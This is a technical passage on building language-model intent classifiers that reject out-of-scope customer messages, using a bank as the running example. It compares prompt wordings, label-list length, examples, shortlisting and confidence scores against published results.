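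The bank's choice should depend on how harmful each kind of error is and how rare out-of-scope messages are. If 1 message in 100 is out of scope, only about 9% of flags would be correct, even with DeepSeek-V3's true and false positive rates on PubMed.

A rule about uncertainty also has little effect if the model seldom treats its own answer as uncertain. In the zero-shot tests in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B (2024) never used an explicit option to abstain from medical multiple-choice questions, although its accuracy was below 50%. Doubting which option is right differs from noticing that no option fits, but an "if unsure" prompt relies on the model acting on doubt in both cases.

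### Asking about membership first

The bank can also use separate prompts for detection and labelling. The model first answers yes or no to whether a message requests any of the listed services, then labels only the messages that got a yes. This lets the bank change the rejection rule without changing the labelling prompt, but most messages need a second call.

*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of a German voice assistant, uses a related two-stage design. In the first stage, the model is asked whether an utterance was clearly intended for the assistant and answers "no" if unsure, which filters out background speech. In the second, it chooses a skill or a fallback label, and one of the fallbacks is "unclear", for ambiguous or noisy utterances. The bank could also separate unclear requests from unsupported ones, because asking a customer to rephrase can help when the message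 is unclear but not when the bank doesn't offer the service.

The bank can also ask the membership question about one label at a time. One of the methods in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) asks whether each candidate is the correct response, then rescales the probabilities of "yes" to add up to one. That works for choosing a label, but for rejection the bank would need the values before rescaling. If every candidate gets a probability of 0.02, rescaling hides the fact that none of them fits, as softmax does in a trained classifier. With 77 intents, this method also requires 77 questions per message.

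A model asked a yes/no question may accept too many inputs. *MisleadQA* (2026) asked models whether a piece of context applied to a question, with "cannot determine" as a third option. For the two kinds of context that did apply, the models were right in 100% and 96% of cases. When the context did not apply, they were right in only 62%, even though its scope was explicit in the text. Deciding whether a message belongs under a label is a different task, but a bank that tries this approach should first check for the same bias towards "yes".

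### Five wordings on an old model

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the wording matters by running five versions of their prompt on Llama-2-70B-Chat (2023), an open model that, unlike ChatGPT, would not change between runs. (The caption of their results table names ChatGPT, but they state explicitly in the text that they switched to Llama.) The results imply that 49% of the test was in scope, which matches Banking77 with 38 of its 77 intents kept. The false alarm rates below follow from that share and the reported recall and F1.

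| Version | Out-of-scope recall | False alarm rate | In-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5% | 26% | 56.8% |
| Role changed from intent detector to out-of-domain detector | 40.8% | 19% | 61.6% |
| Model asked to name new intents | 28.4% | 12% | 63.3% |
| Parts reordered, with the message first | 33.4% | 26% | 51.8% |
| Reason given before the answer | 42.0% | 24% | 55.5% |

The original prompt had the highest recall of the five. Changing the role or asking for new intents made the model reject less often, which lowered both recall and false alarms. A different rule for uncertain cases might reverse much of this change. Reordering the parts lowered recall by 16 points without reducing false alarms, so it made the model worse at telling inputs that fit the known labels from those that don't. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long instructions kept the model from using the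 sentence at the beginning.

The result for changing the model's role is hard to use because it is unclear which wording scored 49.5%. The template printed in the paper already describes the model as an "out-of-domain intent detector", which is supposed to be the changed role.

These results come from a model several generations old, and there seems to be no published repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence is mixed and mostly concerns having the model give its reasons before its answer. When Yang, Nian and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B (2024) for an anomaly score before the explanation, it returned zero every time, so for this model the explanation had to come first. Asking for the score first did not cause this failure in GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

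*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that in two related tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting hallucinations, reasoning improved overall accuracy but reduced recall when the detector had to keep false alarms very low. To find out why, the researchers measured the probability of each answer when they cut the reasoning off after each token. On safe inputs that the model wrongly flagged, the probability of "unsafe" rose as the reasoning went on. A bank that needs a false alarm rate below 1% could have the same problem.

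Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are not clearly better at rejection either. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that they fail on unanswerable questions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) is closer to the case of a missing label, because it removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions. Its main prompt tells the model to reason first and to abstain if no remaining choice is correct, and it states penalties for wrong answers. The same design could also be used to compare prompts for label sets.

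### Naming the unknown

*AD-LLM* tests what happens when the prompt contains more information about the unknown inputs. Each of its five datasets has one category that counts as the anomaly, which makes up 10% to 17% of the test texts. One prompt names only the known categories, and the other also names the anomaly. The model explains its reasoning and then gives an anomaly score between 0 and 1. These are the AUROCs for GPT-4o (2024):

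| Dataset | Known categories | Unknown category | Known names only | Unknown named too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | World | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| BBC News | Business, Politics, Sport, Tech | Entertainment | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| IMDB Reviews | Positive | Negative | 0.935 | 0.967 |
| N24 News | 23 newspaper sections | Food | 0.767 | 0.990 |
| SMS Spam | Ordinary messages | Spam | 0.794 | 0.986 |

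The category names may explain why N24 News gained so much. Its known sections include Health, Well, Travel and Style, and many articles about food would fit at least one of them. Adding "Food" to the prompt provides a label that fits these articles better. In AG News, "World" separates the classes less clearly, because international news can also be about business or technology. The AUROC for AG News hardly changed, and its AUPR fell from 0.72 to 0.63.

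Naming the unknown category turns the task into ordinary classification with one more label. Given the name "Food", for example, the model only has to recognise food articles. A bank cannot name requests it has not foreseen, which are the main reason for having a reject option. One name also covers every anomaly in each of these datasets, whereas the bank's out-of-scope messages could be about crypto wallets, mortgage law or football. Results from prompts that name only the known categories are therefore the better guide to how a detector would handle unexpected inputs. If the bank knows of common requests that it does not support, it can still list them in the prompt, but it should test them separately from other out-of-scope requests.

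Ma and colleagues give the model alternatives in a more realistic way, without revealing the withheld classes. When the known classes cover most of their field, the model first names the broader category they belong to. It then proposes other classes in that category that are missing from the list. For the bank, these might be "mortgage application" and "currency exchange". Finally, it classifies the input using both the known and the proposed classes. The method can only help with near out-of-scope messages if the proposed classes are close to what customers actually ask.

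The *AD-LLM* prompt may also have made rejection harder by asking which category the text "most closely aligns with", since some category is always the closest, even when none fits. Given a news item about an Aborigine-owned tour company, Llama 3.1 8B kept repeating that travel was not listed and that the closest category was Sports, until it ran out of tokens. It produced 552 failed answers on AG News when the prompt listed only the known categories, compared with 48 when "World" was included. Yang, Nian and colleagues exclude these failures from the scores. The failures are under 2% of the test, but if many were like the tour company item, the scores omit some of the cases where rejection was hardest.

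### Describing the labels

Anyone who runs a classifier can supply descriptions of its known labels. In a second experiment, Yang, Nian and colleagues had each model write a paragraph about every category and added these paragraphs to its prompt. When the prompt named only the known categories, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's AUROC on N24 News from 0.767 to 0.879 and Llama 3.1 8B's on IMDB Reviews from 0.737 to 0.904. On AG News, they made little difference to either model. When the prompt also named "Food", they lowered Llama's AUROC on N24 News from 0.878 to 0.790.

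The model wrote these descriptions from the category names and the dataset's original task, so they contain no information from outside the model. They may help by making it spell out what a vague name covers. The instructions for writing them required every list of topics to end with "etc." or "and so on", which leaves each category open-ended and makes it harder for the detector to decide where the category stops. The template for generating descriptions also lists the anomaly category. If the model was given that name while describing the known categories, even the "known names only" results may have benefited from it.

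A description is more useful if it records what the label means in the system that uses it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories, sets up a comparison of three prompts. One gives only the category names, one adds dictionary definitions, and one describes what annotators put in each category. In this collection, "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which no dictionary definition would cover. At the bank, only the people who defined "card not working" know that it includes virtual cards, so they should write its description.

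Even good definitions can leave the overlap between related labels unresolved, because each one describes a single label. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) therefore adds boundary rules. A strong model writes the definitions and rules once, and the system reuses them for every input.

### Missing information and sensitivity to wording

Researchers often find that small changes to a prompt lead to large changes in results. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to *underspecification*, where a prompt leaves out the instructions or the possible labels. They wrote ten minimal prompts and ten full ones for each of seven datasets and ran them on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points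 across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 across the full ones.

They also looked at the probabilities the models gave to the label words. With minimal prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, these ranged from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-31}$. The model was mostly predicting how the text would continue, and the "classification" depended on comparing tiny probabilities. Full instructions usually raised these probabilities and reduced their spread, but lowered accuracy on AG News. Instruction-tuned models with a few labelled examples gave the most stable results.

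The study did not include a reject option, and missing instructions or labels cannot explain all the differences described above. Wang and colleagues' template includes both, as does the short prompt from Xu and colleagues that produced only one rejection in 600 answers. However, the short prompt does not define when a paper "belongs" to a category, so one model may accept only papers on the same topic while another accepts anything in the same field. Defining how close the fit must be is probably the most important addition to a prompt with a reject option, though nobody has tested it separately from other changes.

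### A worked prompt

This prompt covers five of the bank's intents. The program replaces the braces at the end with the customer's message.

```
Decide which of our services, if any, the customer's message asks for.

Services:
- check_balance: the customer wants to know how much money is in an account.
- bill_balance: the customer wants to know how much they owe on a bill.
- transfer: the customer wants to send money to another bank account.
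- card_not_working: the customer cannot use a physical or virtual card.
- report_fraud: the customer reports a payment they did not make.

Rules:
1. Choose a label only if its description covers what the customer wants.
   A shared topic or word is not enough.
2. bill_balance covers amounts only, not due dates or ways to pay.
3. If the customer cannot use a card and also reports a payment they
   did not make, choose report_fraud.
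4. Spelling mistakes, slang and the language of the message do not matter.
5. If the message is vague but could reasonably be a request for one of
   these services, choose that service.
6. If it is clear what the customer wants and no description covers it,
   or if you cannot tell what they want, answer unknown.

Reply with one line and nothing else, either "Intent: " followed by one
label from the list, or "Intent: unknown".

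Message: {message}
```

The bank can check it against messages whose answers the rules settle:

| Message | Correct answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| how are my sports teams doing | unknown | No description covers sport |
| when is my bill due | unknown | Rule 2 excludes due dates |
| can I move money to my crypto wallet | unknown | "transfer" covers bank accounts only |
| my virtual card isn't working | card_not_working | The description includes virtual cards |
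| wats my balence | check_balance | Rule 4 |

Rule 1 sets the criterion for a fit, and rules 5 and 6 replace a general instruction about being unsure. Rule 5 assigns a vague message to a service if the message can reasonably be read that way, because most of this bank's messages are in scope. If a wrong answer does much more harm than a fallback message, the bank could change rule 5 to reject vague messages too. The prompt doesn't ask for reasons, but asking for them might help a small model. The bank should test these changes one at a time on the same labelled messages to see which ones make a difference.

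Rule 2 would need more care in a test with withheld classes. If "bill due" is a withheld intent and the prompt writer had it in mind when writing the rule, the prompt partly describes the unknown class, and measured recall on those messages will be too high. To avoid this, the prompt writer should write the descriptions and rules before anyone draws the split, or without seeing the withheld labels.

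## Choosing the label list and adding examples

A bank that supports 40 services can list all of them in the prompt, merge some into broader labels, or show the model only a few likely ones for each message. It can also add example messages under each label. These choices affect how often the model rejects a message.

### Longer lists

Wang and colleagues used Banking77 to measure the effect of list length. They put 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 randomly chosen intents in ChatGPT's prompt, then tested it on messages from those intents and from 20 withheld ones. They stopped at 40 because ChatGPT limits input length. The table shows ChatGPT's zero-shot results beside those of UniNL, a trained detector that scores an input by its nearest neighbours. The false alarm rates are calculated from the reported recall and F1.

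| Known intents | ChatGPT: recall | ChatGPT: false alarms | UniNL: recall | UniNL: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 2% | 91% | 22% |
| 10 | 52% | 6% | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 49% | 11% | 88% | 27% |
| 30 | 31% | 8% | 78% | 17% |
| 40 | 32% | 12% | 77% | 12% |

ChatGPT's recall fell from 72.6% with 5 intents to 31.9% with 40. At 40 intents, ChatGPT and UniNL had about the same false alarm rate, but UniNL caught more than twice as many out-of-scope messages.

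Wang and colleagues suggest that a longer list interferes with detection because the model confuses more of the labels' meanings. Each added label is another plausible place to put a message that belongs nowhere. A simple calculation shows how far this goes. If every label attracted a withheld message with the same probability $a$, independently of the others, recall with $N$ labels would be

$$r(N)=(1-a)^N.$$

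The result for 5 intents gives $a\approx 6\%$, which predicts a recall of 53% with 10 intents, 28% with 20 and 8% with 40. The prediction for 10 intents is almost exactly right, but those for 20 and 40 are far too low. Later labels reduced recall less than the first ones did, probably because many labels attract the same messages and some messages resemble nothing on the list.

Having more labels to choose from also can't explain why ChatGPT rejected more in-scope messages. If the longer list only made it more willing to accept messages, it should have rejected fewer. It became worse at judging whether a label fits. With 40 intents, it rejected about 12% of in-scope messages and gave another 20% the wrong label.

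The experiment doesn't separate the effect of list length from the effect of similarity between the listed and withheld labels. All 77 intents concern banking, so a longer random list is more likely to include an intent similar to any withheld one. To test length alone, someone could add 35 labels about cooking and travel to a list of five banking intents. If recall still fell, the length of the list would be the cause.

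Using a stronger model from the same period did little to improve the rejection of out-of-scope messages. With 20 intents, GPT-4 (2023) classified 87.5% of in-scope messages correctly, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT, but its out-of-scope recall was only one point higher.

### Do recent models still have the problem?

At least one newer model works well with a much longer list. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) all 150 CLINC150 labels and no examples. It caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, and its F1 of 85.0% implies a false alarm rate of about 3.5%. Some of the improvement over ChatGPT probably comes from the test, because CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are not intents withheld from one narrow domain. Rodrigues and Vas measured out-of-scope recall at only one list length, so a shorter list might have done better. In-scope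 accuracy varied with the list, from about 94% when they split the intents into two lists of 75 to 89.2% with all 150 labels and an out-of-scope option.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of list length more directly, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on tasks such as medical diagnosis. Accuracy fell in every family as the list grew from 5 to 160 candidate answers. It kept falling in lists of up to 640 candidates, and it also fell in a strong closed-source model. Every question had exactly one correct candidate and no reject option, so the results apply directly only to in-scope messages.

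Lin and colleagues then tested whether longer prompts caused the decline. They added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text while keeping the candidates the same. On questions from medical records, scores fell by an average of 2.5 points for Qwen3-30B and 6.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the added text made almost no difference to either model. Prompt length alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, and the main difficulty seems to be comparing many candidates.

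As the list grew, the score of the correct answer dropped sharply, while the scores of the wrong answers stayed fairly stable. This suggests another explanation for ChatGPT's falling recall. For an out-of-scope message, the correct answer is "unknown". If its score also drops as the list grows, the model will reject fewer messages even when none of the new labels is a plausible match. Repeating Lin and colleagues' experiment with a reject option could test this.

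The models also chose candidates near the start of a long list more often, and they found the correct answer less often the later it appeared. A prompt that ends its list with "none_of_the_above", as Parikh and colleagues' prompt does, may therefore put the reject option in the worst place, which is easy to test by moving the option to the top.

### Broader labels

Merging intents shortens the list but makes each label cover more. Arora and colleagues varied both in a controlled experiment:

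1. They defined 20 narrow intents for a shopping assistant, ten about recommending products and ten about evaluating them. One covers requests for laptops under a certain price, for example, and another covers questions about whether a laptop has good reviews. They wrote ten messages for each intent.
2. To create broader intents, they merged up to five randomly chosen narrow ones from the same group of ten. No narrow intent went into more than one merged intent.
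3. They put between one and five of the resulting intents in the label list. Some combinations of many labels and broad labels were impossible because the narrow intents ran out.
4. They used five messages from each narrow intent as examples and tested on the other five, along with three paraphrases of each.
5. They repeated every setting on ten random datasets.

For each label, these prompts included a description and up to five retrieved examples similar to the message, so they were not zero-shot. They also included an instruction to reason before answering. The baseline was SetFit, a small sentence encoder fine-tuned on the same kind of examples and on some altered sentences that stood in for out-of-scope messages.

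AUROC fell as labels became broader and as the list grew, and both effects were larger for every language model than for SetFit. The language models' in-scope accuracy fell less than AUROC as the list grew and hardly changed with label breadth, so broad labels mainly harmed rejection. A likely reason is that a label covering recommendations by price, reviews and delivery date looks much like "any laptop recommendation", so a request for laptops with a good warranty seems to fit even though the label does not include it.

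The size of the gap between the language models and SetFit is less certain, because Arora and colleagues calculated AUROC differently for the two. SetFit gave each message a graded score, while the language models only accepted or rejected it. A change in how readily a model rejects messages can lower an AUROC calculated from accept-or-reject answers, even if the model is just as good at telling the messages apart. For example, suppose a detector with normally distributed scores catches 80% of out-of-scope messages with a false alarm rate of 20%. At a threshold with only 3% false alarms, it would catch 42%. The AUROC from its graded scores would stay at 0.88, but the AUROC from its accept-or-reject answers would drop from 0.80 to 0.70.

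Arora and colleagues recommend fine-grained labels and small label sets, but a bank with a fixed range of services can't always have both. Splitting "transfer" into five narrow intents makes the labels more precise but the list longer. A useful test would compare two labels that each cover two narrow intents with four labels that cover one each, because both lists would cover four intents. The published discussion doesn't include that comparison. Without it, it is safest to merge intents where the broad label has an obvious boundary, such as "any problem with an existing card".

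Difficulty also depends on more than the label list. Two of Arora and colleagues' private datasets use the same 13 intents and the same training examples, but one contains queries to a shopping assistant and the other questions from a forum. Claude 3 Haiku (2024) caught 59% of out-of-scope messages in the first and 4% in the second.

### What examples add

Wang and colleagues repeated their list-length experiment with one, three or five randomly chosen examples per intent. Each cell below gives recall, then the false alarm rate calculated as before.

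| Known intents | No examples | One each | Three each | Five each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% / 2% | 89% / 10% | 83% / 4% | 89% / 10% |
| 10 | 52% / 6% | 77% / 13% | 73% / 8% | 80% / 10% |
| 20 | 49% / 11% | 62% / 14% | 71% / 13% | 66% / 7% |
| 30 | 31% / 8% | 54% / 11% | 53% / 11% | 48% / 4% |
| 40 | 32% / 12% | 46% / 12% | 41% / 7% | 33% / 3% |

Adding one example per intent raised recall at every list length, from 72.6% to 88.5% with 5 intents and from 31.9% to 45.6% with 40. An example shows what kind of message belongs under a label, which a short name may not make clear. The examples probably also made ChatGPT apply the labels more narrowly, because false alarms also rose on all but the longest list.

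Adding more examples had mixed effects. With 40 intents, recall fell back to 32.8% when each intent had five examples, almost the same as with no examples. Wang and colleagues attribute such declines to negative transfer. The examples are all in scope, so the model learns little from them about out-of-scope messages, and they may act as noise.

The false alarm rates suggest that the examples pulled ChatGPT towards accepting messages, rather than only adding noise. Noise alone should have made it worse at handling both in-scope and out-of-scope messages. With 40 intents, however, going from one example to five lowered recall by 13 points and also lowered false alarms from about 12% to 3%. Both also fell with 30 intents, and with 20 when the number of examples rose from three to five. But with 5 or 10 intents, five examples gave the highest recall of all, so in-scope examples don't always have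 this effect.

On long label lists, adding examples lowers recall but also reduces false alarms and improves in-scope accuracy. Suppose a bank has 40 intents and 1 in 100 messages is out of scope. With one example per intent, about 4% of the messages flagged as out of scope would actually be out of scope. With five examples per intent, about 9% would be, and in-scope accuracy would rise from 77% to 87%. A bank that cares most about catching unsupported requests should prefer one example, while one that wants few false alarms should prefer five.

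Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing examples at random may have limited the benefit. A program can instead retrieve examples that resemble the message. If the customer asks when a bill is due, the nearest "bill balance" examples will at least mention bills, and the model can use them to infer that the label covers questions about amounts.

Some prompts also include examples of unknown inputs. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) gave four open models the five in-scope examples most similar to each message. In some prompts they added five random messages from classes outside the training set, marked as unknown. The tests covered three intent datasets with 20% of classes withheld. When the prompt asked for a class or "unknown", the extra examples made only a small difference on average. When it asked only whether the message was an outlier, their effect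 is unclear, because Grote and colleagues report both that the version without unknown examples had the best recall and that adding them improved recall.

*Demonstrations in In-Context Learning for LLMs with Large Label Space* reports that a strong model such as GPT-4 may need no examples when class names are descriptive. Extremely large label sets could still benefit from examples written by people, but automatically generated ones might not help. These findings are about choosing the right class, so they don't show how many examples help a model reject inputs that fit none of the labels.

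### Shortlisting

A system can keep a large label set and still give the language model a short list. A retriever or classifier that uses little compute proposes a few labels for each message, and the language model picks one or rejects the message. Most versions need some labelled examples to build the retriever or classifier, even if the prompt contains none.

Parikh and colleagues retrieved five labels by comparing the message with five examples of each intent. They then put only those five labels and the reject option in the prompt. GPT-3 (2020) produced these results on two private datasets:

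| Dataset | Labels in prompt | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark01 | All 9 | 67% | 89.3% |
| Benchmark01 | 5 retrieved | 97% | 84.6% |
| Benchmark02 | All 13 | 67% | 61.3% |
| Benchmark02 | 5 retrieved | 87% | 60.6% |

The gains are surprisingly large for such short lists. On Benchmark01, retrieval removed only the four labels least similar to the message, which the model should have been least likely to choose anyway. The dataset sizes suggest that each test had only about 30 out-of-scope messages, so chance could account for some of the gain. The recall of Flan-T5-XXL (2022), a smaller model, fell by five points on both datasets.

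GPT-3's loss of in-scope accuracy has a clearer cause. The right label was among the five retrieved for only a little over 85% of messages. When it is missing, the language model can only choose a wrong label or reject the message. Rejection is correct given the shortlist, but it is still a false alarm because the message fits one of the bank's other labels.

Let $h$ be the share of in-scope messages whose right label reaches the shortlist. If the model rejects a share $f_1$ of those messages and a share $r_1$ of the others, the false alarm rate is

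$$f=hf_1+(1-h)r_1.$$

With $h=90\%$, $f_1=3\%$ and $r_1=80\%$, the system wrongly rejects 10.7% of in-scope messages, and three quarters of these errors come from missing labels. A model that is better at detecting when no listed label fits has a higher $r_1$, so it makes more of these errors. The bank could reduce them by checking every rejected message against the remaining labels. This would take an extra call per rejected message, and the system might then accept some out-of-scope messages it had correctly rejected.

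*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) varies the length of the shortlist. A BERT classifier trained on ten examples of each intent assigns probabilities to the labels. When BERT's prediction is uncertain, the program adds labels to the prompt, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities total at least 85%. On validation data, the list included the right label just over 90% of the time.

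On MPGT, a set of conversations with a hospital receptionist robot, this roughly halved the list of eight intents. F1 for out-of-scope messages rose from 13% to 41% with Mixtral 8×7B, from 0% to 12% with Llama 3 70B and from 33% to 45% with a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025). In-scope accuracy changed by less than a percentage point for all three. Judging by the reported accuracies, only 27 test messages were out of scope, so the exact gains are uncertain.

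The same method had little effect on rejection on MIntRec2.0, a set of dialogues from TV shows, although it removed about 80% of the 30 intents. F1 rose from 28% to 29% with DeepSeek-R1 and fell from 9% to 7% with Llama 3. Many of these intents overlap, and people reached only 63% on the same task. A shortlist of the most probable labels keeps those that are hardest to tell apart, so it may not help much when the definitions overlap.

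Training can make a model better at rejecting a shortlist. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five messages for each intent. Each message appeared once with the classifier's top three labels, and once with three random wrong labels and "out of scope" as the answer. On real messages from a deployed assistant with 42 intents, recall rose from 40% to 70% when the language model handled every message, and precision stayed at 51%. In-scope accuracy rose from 77% to 86% on these messages, but fell by 0.2 to 6.3 points on the three HINT3 datasets. As in the formula, the risk is that this training teaches the model to reject whenever the right label is missing, even when the first stage has dropped it by mistake.

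### Keeping every label

Ranking the labels may give some of the benefit of a shortlist without removing any. In *From Haystack to Needle*, Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a batch of messages, trained a small classifier on those answers, and used it to rank the labels for each message. The model then labelled the batch again with the ranked list, and the cycle repeated 15 times before a majority vote. On Banking77, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) started with a macro F1 of 67%. It gained 12.9 points with ranked lists cut to an average of two labels, and 10.1 points with all 77 labels ranked and kept. Voting accounts for part of both gains, since a vote over 15 ordinary answers alone added 2.6 points.

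The full list always contains the right label. In the shortened version, a label that the classifier dropped could not return in a later round, and errors on rare classes sometimes accumulated. However, Vandemoortele and colleagues assume that every message fits a label. Putting the most plausible labels first might make a model more likely to accept an out-of-scope message, so the bank should measure recall before adopting a ranked list.

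Lin and colleagues tried two other ways to keep every candidate under consideration. One splits the list into small groups, picks a winner from each, and compares the winners. The other combines answers from several shuffled lists. With 160 candidates, each method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about 20 points on both HotpotQA and the medical records. If the bank uses groups, it should allow each group to return no winner. Otherwise, an out-of-scope message will reach the final round with the closest label from every group, even though none of them fits.

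The bank can also keep all the label names and shorten the text around them. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* retrieves only the boundary rules relevant to each input and reports nearly the same performance as with every rule in the prompt. For a message about a bill, the prompt would include the rule that separates amounts from due dates and leave out the rules about cards.

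## Turning the answer into a score and setting a threshold

If the model returns only a label or "unknown", the bank gets one recall and one false alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, it can reword the prompt and test again, but it can't predict what rates the new wording will give.

On CLINC150, Rodrigues and Vas's fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1% of out-of-scope queries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6%. But RoBERTa's F1 of 73.0% implies a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, compared with 3.5% for Claude. Neither model is better on both measures, and because Claude gave answers without scores, there is no threshold to adjust for a fair comparison.

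Without new information, the bank could raise Claude's recall only by flagging some accepted messages at random. To reach 95% recall, it would have to flag about 65% of the accepted messages, which would raise the false alarm rate to about two thirds. This rate can't replace a real FPR95.

To trade misses against false alarms, the bank needs a score $S(x)$ that is higher for more suspicious messages. It can obtain one in these ways:

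| Score | Formula | Access needed | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | $S(x)=u$, where $u$ is the model's own estimate, from 0 to 1, that no label fits | Text replies | One call and a few more tokens |
| Probability of the reject option | $S(x)=P(\text{unknown}\mid x)$ | Token probabilities | One pass through the model |
| Agreement over $m$ samples | $S(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=\text{unknown}]$ | Text replies with random sampling | $m$ calls |

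### A confidence the model states

The simplest change is to ask for a number as well as a label. The prompt has to define what the number means. In *AD-LLM*, Yang and colleagues ask for an anomaly score between 0 and 1, but also tell the model to give higher scores when it is "highly confident in your decision". A model that is certain a text is normal could follow that rule and return 0.95. A later step in the prompt ties the score to the text being an anomaly, so most replies probably used the intended scale, but a bank should define only one scale in its prompt.

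Stated scores can rank messages well. GPT-4o's scores gave AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.96 in that benchmark when the prompt named only the known categories. These results don't show that the scores are *calibrated*, which would mean, for example, that about 80% of messages scored 0.8 are out of scope. If a model gives 0.99 where 0.8 would be right and 0.9 where 0.3 would be right, its scores are badly calibrated but still in the correct order, so a threshold between 0.9 and 0.99 works.

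Ties are a bigger problem, because no threshold can separate messages with the same score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right. The entropy of the model's output probabilities, which takes one pass to compute, separates right answers from wrong ones much better. These findings concern confidence in an answer, but a small model asked how sure it is that no label fits could easily have the same problem.

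*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) suggests this happens because a stated confidence is more generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. The paper argues for a different kind of model and doesn't test this explanation. It cites evidence that a model's self-assessment gets worse under distribution shift, which is a serious concern for a score meant to detect unfamiliar requests.

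### The probability of the reject option

Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, number the options in brackets and begin the model's reply with "Best answer: [", so that an option number should come next. If $s_k$ is the log-probability of option $k$'s identifier, then

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

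where $T$ is a temperature fitted on held-out data to make the probabilities better calibrated. The identifier includes the closing bracket, since otherwise option 1 would look like the start of option 12. One pass scores the whole list.

Suppose the model gives one message probabilities of 0.50 for "check_balance", 0.10 for "transfer" and 0.40 for "unknown", and gives another message 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for the same options. Its answer is "check_balance" both times. With a threshold of 0.3 on the probability of "unknown", the bank would flag the first message and accept the second. The fine-tuned model from Zaera and colleagues treats "out of scope" as one more candidate and rejects a message only when that option is more probable than every label. That rule is one possible threshold, but not necessarily the right one for the bank.

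If the list has no reject option, the bank can use one minus the highest label probability as the score. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) scores out-of-scope queries from CLINC150 by the top probability. This score has the same weakness as a trained classifier's maximum softmax probability. Saeed and colleagues tested a similar case by removing the correct option from their test items, so that every remaining answer was wrong. A threshold on the top probability, set to allow 10% errors, held back only about 35% of the answers from fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B (both 2025). A stricter threshold would have held back more of them, but also more correct answers on other items.

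Another candidate is the total probability that the model assigns to the listed identifiers before any rescaling. A low total means that more of the probability is on other outputs. In the same study, answers with a high total were more likely to be wrong on the two Qwen models, so a low total predicted errors with AUROCs of only 0.25 and 0.20.

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into $B$ groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence $\bar c_b$ with its accuracy $\bar a_b$. The *expected calibration error* is

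$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar c_b-\bar a_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ the total. Saeed and colleagues measured it on CLINC150 with 15 intents, a "none of the above" option and a test that was half out of scope. Qwen3-4B was right 86.8% of the time with an error of 0.119, so its confidence was off by about 12 points on average. Qwen3-0.6B was right 68.0% of the time with an error of 0.189. Fine-tuning on other tasks and fitting a temperature lowered the errors to 0.066 and 0.153, compared with 0.038 and 0.018 on the kinds of data used for the fitting. The correction carried over only partly, and hardly at all for the smaller model.

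Evidence on whether token probabilities beat stated confidence is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* favours token probabilities, while Rafe and Das cite earlier work in which token probabilities were less reliable than stated confidence after preference tuning. A bank with access to both can compare them by scoring the same few hundred messages each way.

A bank that receives only the final probabilities can still change their temperature. Rafe and Das prove that raising each probability to the power $T/T'$ and rescaling gives the values at a new temperature $T'$. For example, going from $T=1$ to $T'=2$ turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. Rounding limits this method because very small probabilities can become zero. Jev, the hosted model in their study, returns two decimals, so reject probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0001 are both returned as 0.00 and remain zero at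 any new temperature.

### Agreement over repeated samples

The bank can also ask the same question several times with random sampling and count how often the answer is "unknown". This works with any service that returns text, but nine calls cost about nine times as much as one.

If the model answers without reasoning first, the share of "unknown" replies estimates the probability of the reject option at the sampling temperature. One pass gives this probability exactly if token probabilities are available, while nine samples estimate a true probability of 0.5 with a standard error of 17 percentage points. Repeated sampling adds more when the model reasons first, because the probability of its final token then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that sample. In both cases, the share of "unknown" replies among $m$ samples has only $m+1$ possible values, so three samples give four possible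 scores.

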